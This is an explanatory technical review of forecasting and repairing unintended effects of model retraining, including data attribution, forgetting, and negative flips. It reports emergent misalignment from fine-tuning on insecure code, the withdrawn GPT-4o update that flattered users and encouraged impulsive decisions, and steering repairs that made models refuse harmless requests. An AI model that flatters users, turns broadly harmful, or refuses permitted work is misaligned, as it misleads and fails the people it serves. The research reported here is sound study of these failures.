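Researchers usually grade these methods with the linear datamodeling score. For each test case, they rank a set of training subsets by predicted result and by actual result, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. The score is the average correlation over all test cases. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for the noise that randomness in training adds to the score.

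Scores can be far below MAGIC's 0.97. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports experiments with training data divided into 8 or 12 groups, in which a linear datamodel scored 0.341 in one setting and 0.032 in another. One likely reason is that adding up values ignores how examples interact. *GRASP* (2026) criticizes additive scores for this and describes them as brittle when the data contain duplicates or clusters. Video from test drives contains many near-duplicates. Suppose two nearly identical frames show the same half-hidden sign. Removing either one changes almost nothing, so a method that scores frames one at a time gives both a value near zero. Adding those values gives a prediction that removing both frames will also change little, even though the model would lose its only examples of that scene.

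### Forecasting the average

Developers of large models often train a much smaller model on each candidate dataset and choose the dataset that gives the best result. This works if small and large models rank the datasets alike. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that they generally do, even when the large model takes 175 times as much computation, but that the results of some much smaller models did not correlate well with the large model's.

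*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports on more than 20,000 training runs. With the usual step sizes, the rank correlation between small and large language models' scores across datasets stayed below 0.75. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.75 means the small model puts about 22% of dataset pairs in the wrong order. Very small steps improved agreement on nearly every measure. A team with a compact detector can avoid the problem by training the real model on each dataset, as the stop-sign team does with its many candidates.

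Scaling laws for mixtures replace the ranking with an equation. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes a version that extends the scaling curve for a single dataset:

L(N, P, k) = E(k) + a/N^α + b/P^β

Here N is the amount of training data, P is the number of weights, and k is the data mixture, for example 70% daytime and 30% nighttime data. E(k) is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. Researchers fit the constants to the results of small training runs, then search for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

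In this version the mixture affects only E(k), so the best mixture is the same at every size. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best mixture can change with size. Its law, fitted only to small models, gave a mixture for a language model with 700 million weights and 16 billion tokens of training text. At that size, this mixture worked better than the one that was best for 200 million weights and 8 billion tokens.

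Matching the training data to the proportions expected in use may not work either. In experiments with four sources of text, *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) found that the best training mixture always differed from the mixture the model would face, unless the model would face only one source. If this also holds for detectors, a car that drives at night 30% of the time does not necessarily need 30% night images. But the paper's scaling laws predict average loss, and the evidence comes from language models. To predict how often a detector misses pedestrians at night, a team would have to measure those misses separately in its small training runs and fit a law to them.

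### Which old answers will a correction break?

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, tried to predict which of a model's correct answers would become wrong after a given correction. They took three language models with 0.4 to 3 billion weights and corrected one wrong answer at a time. After each correction, they checked examples from 36 tasks that the models had learned earlier. The models typically forgot 1% to 10% of these examples.

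Some of the losses look arbitrary. Correcting one model's answer to a question about research methods caused the model to misjudge whether "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" are duplicates.

Jin and Ren used records of earlier corrections to train a second model to forecast which answers a new correction will break. It takes the corrected example and an old example and predicts whether the original model will now get the old one wrong. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the new correction and lists the old examples that earlier corrections often broke. They scored both by F1, which combines precision p and recall r as 2pr/(p + r), here multiplied by 100. If a correction breaks 100 answers and the forecast lists 100 candidates, of which 50 are right, F1 is 50.

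| Language model | Weights changed by the correction | Baseline F1 | Trained forecast F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0 | Last layer only | 63.0 | 79.3 |
| BART0 | All | 55.8 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large | All | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | A small added set (LoRA) | 41.4 | 43.0 |

For the FLAN-T5 models, the trained forecast hardly improves on the baseline. For BART0, on kinds of task missing from the records, the trained forecast scored 50.1 and the baseline 46.2. Much of what can be forecast, then, is that some answers are prone to flip whatever the team corrects. A team that records which test cases flipped in past updates would already have a good part of this forecast.

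Jin and Ren also tried forecasting from gradient interference, using only the features in the network's last layer. This reached an F1 of 59 to 70 when the correction changed only that layer. When the correction changed all the weights, F1 fell to 43.3 for BART0 and 12.7 for FLAN-T5 Large. Recall also fell as corrections accumulated, because the forecasting model had learned from the original version of the network, which was now forgetting more examples.

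Even an imperfect forecast of which old examples a model will forget can be useful. When Jin and Ren corrected a series of errors in BART0, its accuracy on the old examples dropped by 9.3%. Mixing random old examples into the training reduced the drop to 5.8%, and mixing in those forecast to be forgotten reduced it to 1.6%.

Their later work, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024), examines the effect of training on an entire new task. They fine-tuned OLMo models separately on 85 tasks and measured how each task affected about 140,000 documents from the original training data. The resulting table, with one row per task, followed a fairly simple pattern, and three components accounted for at least 69% of its variation. Jin and Ren could therefore estimate the row for a new task from a few known entries, as a film service estimates a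 customer's ratings from those of similar customers. The best F1 score for these estimates was 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the best score was about 44.

This method does not strictly make its forecast before training, because it needs measurements on 30 old examples from a model that has already learned the new task, or at least started to. The variant that needs less compute takes these measurements after the first 10% of training. Reading the new data cannot replace them, because the similarity between a new task and an old document had almost no correlation with forgetting (an absolute value below 0.1 on every measure). More recent and capable models also showed more complicated patterns.

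### Does a larger change in outputs mean more forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a single number that predicts forgetting without any old data. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models' outputs,

Σ p_old(y) · ln(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

summed over the possible outputs y and averaged over inputs from the new task. If the old model gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new one gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. For identical outputs it is zero.

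Besides their main experiments on language models and a robot model, the researchers ran a simpler one that they could repeat many times. They took a small image network that had learned to classify clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothes. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (measured by R²), whereas measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language model experiments, the divergence accounted for 71%.

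The researchers also tested whether the divergence matters more than the training method. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more probable. Reinforcement learning generally caused less divergence and less forgetting. The researchers also chose a set of correct labels that kept the divergence as low as possible, which they could do because any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels, however, caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

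In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. The correlation across their language models, methods and tasks was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on general-knowledge questions in two ways. Training on its own correct answers gave a divergence of 39.3 and lowered its scores on other tasks by 34.6 percentage points. Training on a larger model's answers gave a higher divergence, 48.4, but lowered those scores by only 28.9 points.

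The two correlations are not directly comparable. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, while Chen and colleagues calculated a straight-line correlation across several tasks. The size of the divergence differs greatly between tasks. With a small Qwen model, reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles produced a divergence of 34.9 and a loss of 0.9 points, while supervised training on general knowledge produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points. Pooling such tasks weakens the correlation, even if divergence predicts the loss well within each task. The Llama comparison is harder to explain this way, because the model and the task were the same.

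Both groups agree that reinforcement learning kept the divergence and the forgetting low, and they attribute this to training on the model's own current answers. They disagree about whether the divergence is a good enough guide for choosing between two supervised runs, and Chen and colleagues' evidence suggests that it often isn't. Measuring the divergence requires outputs from the new model, so a team can use it to monitor training but not to decide beforehand which data to add.

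### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models then also behaved harmfully in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) highlights the most informative control, in which Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The two datasets contain nearly identical text, so a forecast based on the code alone would have been the same for both.

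Published rates depend heavily on which questions the researchers ask. The persona-subspace paper measured broad misalignment at 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. It attributes the effect to internal features that represent a kind of character, or persona, and that were in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking these features throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0.0%, and adding them to a model without any fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse rather than diluting it.

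*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports the effect in models trained on incorrect answers in several fields other than coding, in models trained with reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training. One feature, which the paper calls a "toxic persona", had a particularly strong influence on the misalignment. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the misalignment, even if the data was unrelated to it.

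The subject of the data is also a poor guide to its effect when that subject seems harmful. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of persona features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did.

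Several groups now try to predict from a dataset how training on it will change a model. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) used training examples that seemed unrelated to the bias being studied and had passed keyword checks and screening by humans and language models. The examples still shifted the model's preferences far more than ordinary data did. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a language model reads a dataset and lists the changes in behaviour it rates most likely, each specific enough to test. A team could use this list to write extra tests even if many of the predictions are wrong. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) provides a benchmark for forecasts of broad misalignment. Its results are encouraging but cover only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples, and it concludes that the forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide the choice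 of training data.

Emergent misalignment gives no reason to expect badly labelled signs to make a stop-sign detector hostile, because the detector has not learned any personas from text and can output only boxes, labels and confidence scores. Narrow training may still strengthen a general feature the detector already has, as it can in language models. Training on many half-hidden signs, for example, might make it more likely to report any object that is only partly visible. The experiments on emergent misalignment do not test this, because they all use language models.

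### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

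OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

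Additive forecasts fail here too, because the separate results did not predict the combined one. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. To confirm it, the company would have to train versions of the model with some of the changes left out, and even three changes give eight combinations. Neither account includes such a comparison.

Before release, the finished model generally did well on prepared test sets, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. None of the release tests measured flattery, although the company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

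The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had begun to reward. A model that had learned to please its users would tend to do well in the test. The stop-sign project guards against a similar weakness by keeping its verification data from the developers.

A detector does not learn from users' approval, so nothing in its training would lead it to flatter them. The failure in testing could more easily happen with a detector. A team might find that new night images, a different loss function and a smaller network each improve the detector on their own, then combine them in one release, which could still miss more signs. The team's requirement, "detect the sign in 95% of frames", is much easier to test than OpenAI's "do not flatter". But such a test covers only hazards somebody has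 listed, and the developers of the prostate-cancer system had not listed a tissue map that marked too little tissue.

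## Can one failure be fixed without causing another?

Engineers can often fix a particular failure, and for some networks they can prove that the fix holds for a whole region of inputs. They have less control over what else changes. Methods that repair many failures also tend to break many correct answers, and methods that protect correct answers often leave some failures unfixed.

A repair method starts with a trained model and a set of inputs that the model gets wrong. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods into three families. Model-level methods retrain the whole network, usually on changed data. Layer-level methods modify particular layers or add to the network's structure. Neuron-level methods search for the neurons behind the failure and change only those neurons' weights. A neuron is a single unit that combines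 many inputs into one number.

### Retraining on images like the failures

HUDD is a model-level method for finding what a network's failures have in common. For every image the network got wrong, HUDD computes heatmaps, which show how strongly each part of the network contributed to the answer, and groups images with similar heatmaps. For a stop-sign detector, one group might contain signs behind branches and another signs in low sun, although HUDD was given no information about branches or sun. It then picks representative images from each group, finds similar images in a separate pool, and uses those matches to retrain the network.

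If the pool holds too few such images, engineers can use DeepRepair to make more. It learns the visual style of the failures and redraws ordinary images in that style before fine-tuning. Both methods can change every weight in the network, so the correction may also affect how the network handles other images.

### A guarantee for a region of inputs

A layer-level method called REASSURE can guarantee a correction for infinitely many inputs at once. It works on networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The possible inputs to such a network divide into regions within which no neuron switches between these two behaviors, and in each region the output is a different linear function of the input.

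Suppose a detector's only input is h, the fraction of a stop sign that is hidden, and it reports a sign if its score is at least 0.5. Between h = 0.3 and h = 0.5, the score is 0.6 − 1.5(h − 0.3), which falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The safety requirement covers signs up to half hidden, but the detector misses those that are more than about 37% hidden.

1. Find the region that contains the failures, here h from 0.3 to 0.5.
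2. Calculate the smallest linear correction that satisfies the requirement throughout the region. Adding h − 0.3 to the score leaves it at 0.6 at one end and raises it to 0.5 at the other. The corrected score is still linear, so it cannot be lower anywhere between the two ends. With many inputs, a linear programming solver does this calculation.
3. Build a small support network that outputs 1 inside the region and drops to 0 just outside it, to switch the correction on and off.
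4. Attach the correction and the support network to the original network.

The two values at the ends prove that the repaired detector finds the sign for every h in the region. Outside the region and a narrow strip at its edge, the repair changes no scores, so it cannot make a correct answer wrong there.

The guarantee leaves out many of the inputs a real detector would meet on the road. A photograph of the same sign from a metre further back has different pixel values, so it may belong to another region. A network with 100 ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, patterns of active and inactive neurons. Many of these never occur, but there would still be too many regions for engineers to repair one by one.

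The proof also assumes that the requirement is right for every input in the region. If the region includes images of a half-hidden red advertisement, the repaired detector reports a stop sign for those images too, and the proof is still valid.

Another weakness is at the edge of the region, where the correction disappears within a narrow strip, so a tiny change in the input can change the answer. This may partly explain why You and colleagues found that, after a REASSURE repair of a network that reads handwritten digits, deliberate tiny changes to the pixels caused errors about 10% more often than before. They could apply the method to only two of their five networks, because it needs at least three consecutive fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before.

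### Changing a few neurons

Arachne, a neuron-level method for image networks, uses gradients to find weights that strongly affect the failures but have less effect on correct answers. It then tries many new values for these weights, keeping and recombining the best ones.

*Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ASTRA, a method that repairs language models that write code by calculating the new values directly. When a software library removes an option from one of its functions, a model that learned the old version keeps using the option, and its programs fail. ASTRA starts with one such task and a correct solution.

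1. Run the model on the correct solution with four differently worded versions of the task. Record each token where the model prefers a wrong token or prefers the right one only narrowly. In the paper's example, the model wants to write a comma and a further option where the function call should end with a closing parenthesis.
2. Score each neuron by how much it contributes to the difference between the right token's score and the wrong token's score, and select the neurons with the highest scores.
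3. Solve a small system of linear equations for a change to these neurons' outputs that gives all the right tokens a sufficient lead.
4. Run the repaired model and repeat the first and third steps, up to ten times, because the calculation is only approximately right for larger changes.

An invented example with two neurons shows how fixing one error can cause another. At one point in a program, the correct next symbol is a parenthesis, but its score is 0.4 below the comma's. To put it 0.6 ahead, retraining must raise its score relative to the comma's by 1.0. The two neurons have activity levels of 2 and 1 at this point. The smallest change to their effects, measured by the sum of squares, adds 0.4 per unit of activity for the first neuron and 0.2 for the second, since 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.0. But the first neuron is also active in other programs. Where its activity is 1.5 and the comma is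 correct, the parenthesis now gains 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which causes a new error if the comma was ahead by less than that.

Gu and colleagues repair a model's failure on one known task at a time, then pose the task again in different words. Averaged over three models and two programming languages, the share of programs that passed their tests at the first attempt rose from 20.1% to 66.7%, compared with 48.4% for the best competing method. These figures measure how well a particular correction holds, not how many unknown failures it prevents. Side effects on unrelated code were small in the models with 8 and 9 billion weights but larger in the one with a billion, where the same number of changed neurons is a larger share of the network.

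Gu and colleagues also found that the neurons usually identified as causing a failure are mostly not the best ones to change. The number of neurons in both groups, divided by the number in either, was 0.15 to 0.20. If each group had 100 neurons, only about 26 to 33 would be in both.

### Sixteen methods compared

In a study presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, You et al. compared 16 repair methods on five image classifiers under the same conditions. Earlier papers had used different data, and some had repaired a network with part of the test set, which makes a method look better than it is. The 2026 study used separate images for training, for repair, for choosing the best repaired version and for the final test, and ran each method three times.

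| Images | Network | Layers | Accuracy before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet5 | 8 | 97.90% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | FaceNet | 11 | 90.33% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | VGG16 | 42 | 86.22% |
| The same, partly without colour (CIFAR-10S) | ResNet18 | 69 | 65.54% |
| Photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | DenseNet121 | 249 | 71.70% |

The next table gives the average for each family. The repair rate is the share of the old network's failures on the test images that the repaired network gets right. (The paper's formula divides by all test images. But one method has a rate above 70% on the digits, where the network was already 97.9% accurate, so the published rates must be shares of the failures.)

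| Family | Methods | Repair rate | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flips, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | 6 | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Layer-level | 2 | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Neuron-level | 8 | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

The repair rates look much larger than the flip rates because they are shares of a much smaller number of images. The CIFAR-10 network got 13.78% of its images wrong. A model-level method that repaired 14.82% of those would correct about 2.0% of all images and, at the average rate of negative flips, break 1.9%. A neuron-level method with average rates would correct 1.0% and break 1.7%.

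Methods that change the network more tend to repair more failures but also cause more new ones. Editable Training, which retrains a network with a different loss function, fixed about 36% of the failures but caused negative flips on about 12% of the images. GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspicious weights, neither repaired nor broke anything on four of the five datasets. Of the 63 combinations of method and dataset that You and colleagues analysed, only 11 repaired more than 5% of the failures without reducing accuracy, and 10 of those used model-level methods.

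Repairs also affected properties that an accuracy test does not measure. You and colleagues tested robustness by recording how often an attacker could turn a correct answer into a wrong one by changing the pixels very slightly. Apricot, a method that adjusts a network's weights using 20 other networks trained on parts of the data, reduced successful attacks on the digits by about 70%. HUDD was among the best methods for improving accuracy, with a gain of about 5% on CIFAR-10S, but it made the networks easier to attack on all five datasets. The researchers suspect that it adapted the networks too closely to a small number of failures.

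The researchers measured fairness by comparing true and false positive rates between groups, defined by race in the face images and by colour in CIFAR-10S. Most methods made little difference. INNER, a neuron-level method, reduced the gap by 33.66% on the faces, while 3M-DNN, a layer-level method, widened it by 44.06%. Layer-level methods have the lowest average rate of negative flips, so a team that chose one for that reason alone could have made the network treat people less equally.

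Results were weaker on the larger networks. Apricot repaired over 70% of the failures on the digits and raised accuracy by 1.18%. On CIFAR-10S it repaired 2.62% of the failures and lowered accuracy by 0.66%, and on ImageNet it lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Arachne repaired only 0.34% of the ImageNet failures. Fine-tuning on failure-like images did better at this size, and You and colleagues recommend it for large models. However, the larger networks also had harder tasks, so the experiment does not separate the effects of size and difficulty. Even the largest network is small by current standards, and all the tests used images.

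You et al. conclude that no single method gives the best repair while also improving accuracy and preserving fairness, robustness and earlier correct answers. They cite an interview study in which practitioners gave two reasons for not using these methods, fear of such side effects and a lack of confidence that the methods work.

Running time also limits the choice of method. On the digits, a REASSURE repair took 13 seconds and HUDD about a minute, while Editable Training took 78 hours. Apricot took 227 hours on CIFAR-10, which is a long time if a model needs several rounds of repair.

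### Harmless requests close to the repaired failure

A broad test may miss the damage a repair causes if that damage mainly affects cases resembling the original failure. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *PatchBench*, using language models that had given harmful help they should have refused. They collected 400 such failures, 50 from each of eight models, and tested repairs on four of the smaller models. The repairs used steering, which adds numbers associated with refusal to a model's internal values while it runs, without changing its weights.

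For each failure, Canesse and colleagues used the original request, 19 variants with the same harmful aim, and 10 harmless requests. Half of the harmless requests share the original's structure, and the other half share some of its words. A good repair makes the model refuse the 20 harmful requests and still answer the 10 harmless ones. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. The table shows some of the results before and after repair.

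| Model and steering method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, CAST | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | 68.3% → 68.2% |
| Gemma 4B, CAST | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | 58.4% → 57.9% |
| Gemma 4B, AST | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | 58.4% → 41.2% |
| Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | 66.5% → 61.6% |
| Mistral 7B, AlphaSteer | 32.2% → 73.2% | 99.2% → 95.8% | 62.0% → 51.7% |

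Steering Llama with CAST hardly changed its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the model refused 29% of harmless requests similar to the failures, up from 3%. A team that checked only MMLU would have thought the repair was precise. Mistral steered with AlphaSteer still answered nearly all such requests, but its MMLU score fell by ten points. A team therefore needs to test both general knowledge and responses to these harmless requests.

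The type of damage also varied. Some repaired models refused harmless requests because of particular words, and others because of the form of the question. An automatic classifier identified the refusals. It agreed with human judges on 92.6% of 202 responses and missed refusals more often than it reported false ones, so the actual loss of compliance with harmless requests may be slightly larger than measured.

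A team could run the same kind of test on a detector, although it could not predict the outcome from these results. After repairing failures on half-hidden stop signs, the team could test the detector on other half-hidden signs and on half-hidden objects of similar shape and colour that are not signs.

### Training on old examples and old answers

Teams can also try to protect correct answers during retraining. The simplest way is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. The loss then has two parts:

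average loss on the new data + λ × average loss on the stored old data

where λ sets how much the old data count. In the malware study described earlier, retraining on all the data prevented almost two thirds of the negative flips. Replay costs storage and computation, and a hospital may not be allowed to keep old patient records for the purpose.

Even full replay leaves some negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) started from a text classifier's existing weights and trained it further on all the old and new data together. On three text datasets, 1.6% to 2.8% of test cases were still negative flips.

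Distillation trains the new model to match the old model's outputs as well as the correct labels. Yan and colleagues give more weight to examples that the old model classified correctly. Their training method minimises

average loss on the labels + λ Σ [a + b·c(x)] · ½‖s_new(x) − s_old(x)‖²

Here s(x) is the list of scores a model gives the possible labels, and the last factor measures how far apart the two models' scores are. The value c(x) is 1 if the old model was right on example x and 0 if it was wrong. With a = 1 and b = 5, the best setting tested, a difference from the old model counts six times as much on examples the old model got right as on those it got wrong.

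For two networks of the same design trained on the same ImageNet photographs, the weighted method reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of the test images and raised the error rate slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Ordinary distillation, with b = 0, left negative flips at 3.90% and raised the error rate to 31.12%. For an update to a larger network, the weighted method reduced negative flips from 4.89% to 2.92% but raised the error rate from 25.85% to 26.53%. The update therefore lowered the error rate by 3.7 points instead of 4.4.

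Imitating the old model only on examples it got right (a = 0, b = 1) lowered negative flips only to 5.25%. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples to avoid negative flips. Putting too much weight on the examples the old model got right also did harm, since b = 20 produced more flips than no distillation.

Averaging the scores of several networks can further reduce negative flips, which are inputs that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong. When Yan and colleagues replaced one group of 16 networks with another and averaged the scores within each group, negative flips fell to 1.70% with no loss of accuracy. But a car using this method would have to run 16 networks on every frame.

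### Mixing old and new weights

Schumann and colleagues reduce flips after training has finished. They take a weighted average of each weight in the old and new models:

w = (1 − α)·w_old + α·w_new

The mixed model is the old model at α = 0 and the new one at α = 1. (Schumann and colleagues use α for the old model's share instead.) The team trains on all the data with the ordinary loss, then picks an α that keeps most of the new accuracy with few flips.

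The pedestrian detector from the section on unintended changes shows how averaging the weights from before and after retraining can help. One training step raised the missed pedestrian's score from 0.30 to 0.72, but also raised the reflective post's score from 0.10 to 0.52, just above the limit of 0.5. In such a simple detector, averaging the weights also averages the scores. At α = 0.5, where α is the share given to the new weights, the pedestrian scores 0.51 and the post 0.31, so the detector classifies both correctly. Any α between about 0.48 and 0.95 works, because the training step raised the pedestrian's score more than necessary.

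Averaging the weights of two large networks does not simply average their answers. It worked in these experiments because the new model started from the old one's weights and stayed fairly close to them. A model trained separately, starting from the original pretrained network, ended up about three times as far from the old model, and most mixtures of the two were inaccurate.

For requests to a virtual assistant, interpolation reduced negative flips from 2.8% to 1.4%, with no meaningful change in accuracy (83.2% to 83.4%). For banking questions, flips fell from 1.6% to 0.8%, but accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 85.5%. The method does not slow the model down in use, and the team can try many values of α without retraining. It worked less well when the update added new categories, because the old model had not been trained on them. On news articles, 3.6% of the test cases were still negative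 flips after interpolation.

### An adapter trained on two models

Updates of language models often replace the whole underlying model, so its weights may have no counterparts to average with. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights that fits a language model to one task. They start with the new model's adapter and train it further on the task, comparing its predictions with the correct text one token at a time. If the adapter predicts the right token, training pulls its probabilities towards those of the new model. If it predicts a wrong one, training pulls them towards the old model's. In symbols, the loss is the average over all tokens of

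m · KL(old, adapter) + (1 − m) · KL(new, adapter)

where m is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and KL is the divergence described in the previous section.

The method worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, negative flips fell from 10.27% to 6.10% and accuracy rose from 72.91% to 79.53% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. Echterhoff and colleagues think the adapter combines knowledge from both versions. Part of the gain could also come from the additional training.

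For the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, flips on the same test rose from 3.09% to 3.33%. Imitating the old model did harm when that model was very weak. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems. On those problems, the adapter for Phi 1.5 reduced negative flips from 2.01% to 1.97% but lowered accuracy from 30.02% to 26.99%.

### Keeping a margin for the old categories

Adding categories is particularly likely to cause negative flips, because each new category competes with the existing ones. A detector that learns to recognise electric scooters may start to label some bicycles as scooters. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these errors by preserving the margin, which is the difference between the right category's score and the highest score of any other.

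During training, they add a fixed number k to the score of every new category. An image from an old category then has to beat the new categories by k more than usual to get the same loss. When training is over they remove k, which leaves the old categories with a larger lead. Used alone, this makes the model worse at the new categories, so Ricci and colleagues add two distillation terms of the kind Yan and colleagues use:

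loss with k + λ·D(model, old model) + λ·D(model, separate new model)

D is the weighted difference between two models' outputs. The team trains the separate new model on all the categories in the ordinary way, so the method requires training two models for each update.

In the main ImageNet test, the old model was trained to recognise 500 categories and the new one 1,000. Negative flips on images from the old categories fell from 9.15% to 6.09%, while the overall error rate barely changed, from 32.88% to 32.76%. The error rate for the old categories fell from 28.40% to 24.68%. Since half the test images are from the new categories, their error rate must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. That rise could outweigh the improvement on the old categories if the new category is a kind of road user that the detector must recognise.

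### Do the old errors survive?

Keeping the new model close to the old one could also preserve the old model's errors. The earlier formula linking flips to accuracy gives the share of positive flips, which are old errors that the update corrected. The table compares each update with and without protection.

| Update | Negative flips | Positive flips | Accuracy of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
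| Weighted distillation, same design | 6.44% → 2.35% | 6.39% → 2.12% | 69.7% → 69.5% |
| Weighted distillation, larger network | 4.89% → 2.92% | 9.28% → 6.63% | 74.2% → 73.5% |
| Interpolation, assistant requests | 2.8% → 1.4% | 4.2% → 3.0% | 83.2% → 83.4% |
| Interpolation, banking questions | 1.6% → 0.8% | 5.1% → 3.5% | 86.3% → 85.5% |
| MUSCLE, Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 10.27% → 6.10% | 10.44% → 12.89% | 72.9% → 79.5% |
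| Margin-preserving training, old ImageNet categories | 9.15% → 6.09% | 6.30% → 6.96% | 71.6% → 75.3% |

Distillation and interpolation reduce the number of new errors, but they also leave more old errors uncorrected. Between two networks of the same design, weighted distillation prevented about two thirds of the negative flips (new errors) and about two thirds of the positive flips (corrections). As a result, 93% of the old network's errors remained after the update, compared with 79% without distillation. When the new network was larger, distillation prevented negative flips on 1.97% of the images but also prevented corrections on 2.65%. That is worthwhile only if a new error is at least 1.35 times as harmful as an old error left uncorrected.

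MUSCLE and margin-preserving training were exceptions in these two tests. Both reduced negative flips and increased positive ones, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Both also use a source of good answers besides the old model. But MUSCLE's gain came from two versions of about equal ability that made different mistakes. Margin-preserving training was tested on adding categories, not on repairing a known failure, and it moved errors to the new categories.

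Fixing a failure sharpens the conflict between learning the right answers and matching the old model's, because the failure is one of the old model's answers. If the old model missed a pedestrian, the label in Yan and colleagues' method pulls the new model towards the right answer, while the distillation term with a = 1 pulls it back towards the miss. A team could apply the distillation term to everything except the failing slice. In Yan and colleagues' test, leaving out all the old model's errors gave up most of the protection against new failures, but one slice would be a much smaller omission.

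Echterhoff and colleagues argue that if a new model cannot answer correctly, it should at least make the same mistake as the old one, because users may have learned to cope with it. The same reasoning applies to engineers who have built a car with safeguards against its detector's known weaknesses. But preserving errors does not help people whom the old model treated badly, and Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method may pass on the old model's biases.

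### Leaving the model alone

A team can also keep the old model and change the system around it. You et al. tested a halfway solution that runs the original and repaired networks together and combines their answers, for example by averaging their confidence. In a test on the face images, this reduced negative flips, successful attacks and the gap between groups, while keeping accuracy relatively high. The system has to run both networks on every input, which may be too slow for a car's computer.

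A rule can cover a failure that engineers can describe. For example, a rule can make a car stop wherever its map lists a stop sign, even if a branch hides the sign from the camera. Somebody has to keep the map up to date, because the car would also stop for a sign that the council has removed. The rule would not help at a temporary sign that the map doesn't list. Each new rule can also conflict with existing ones.

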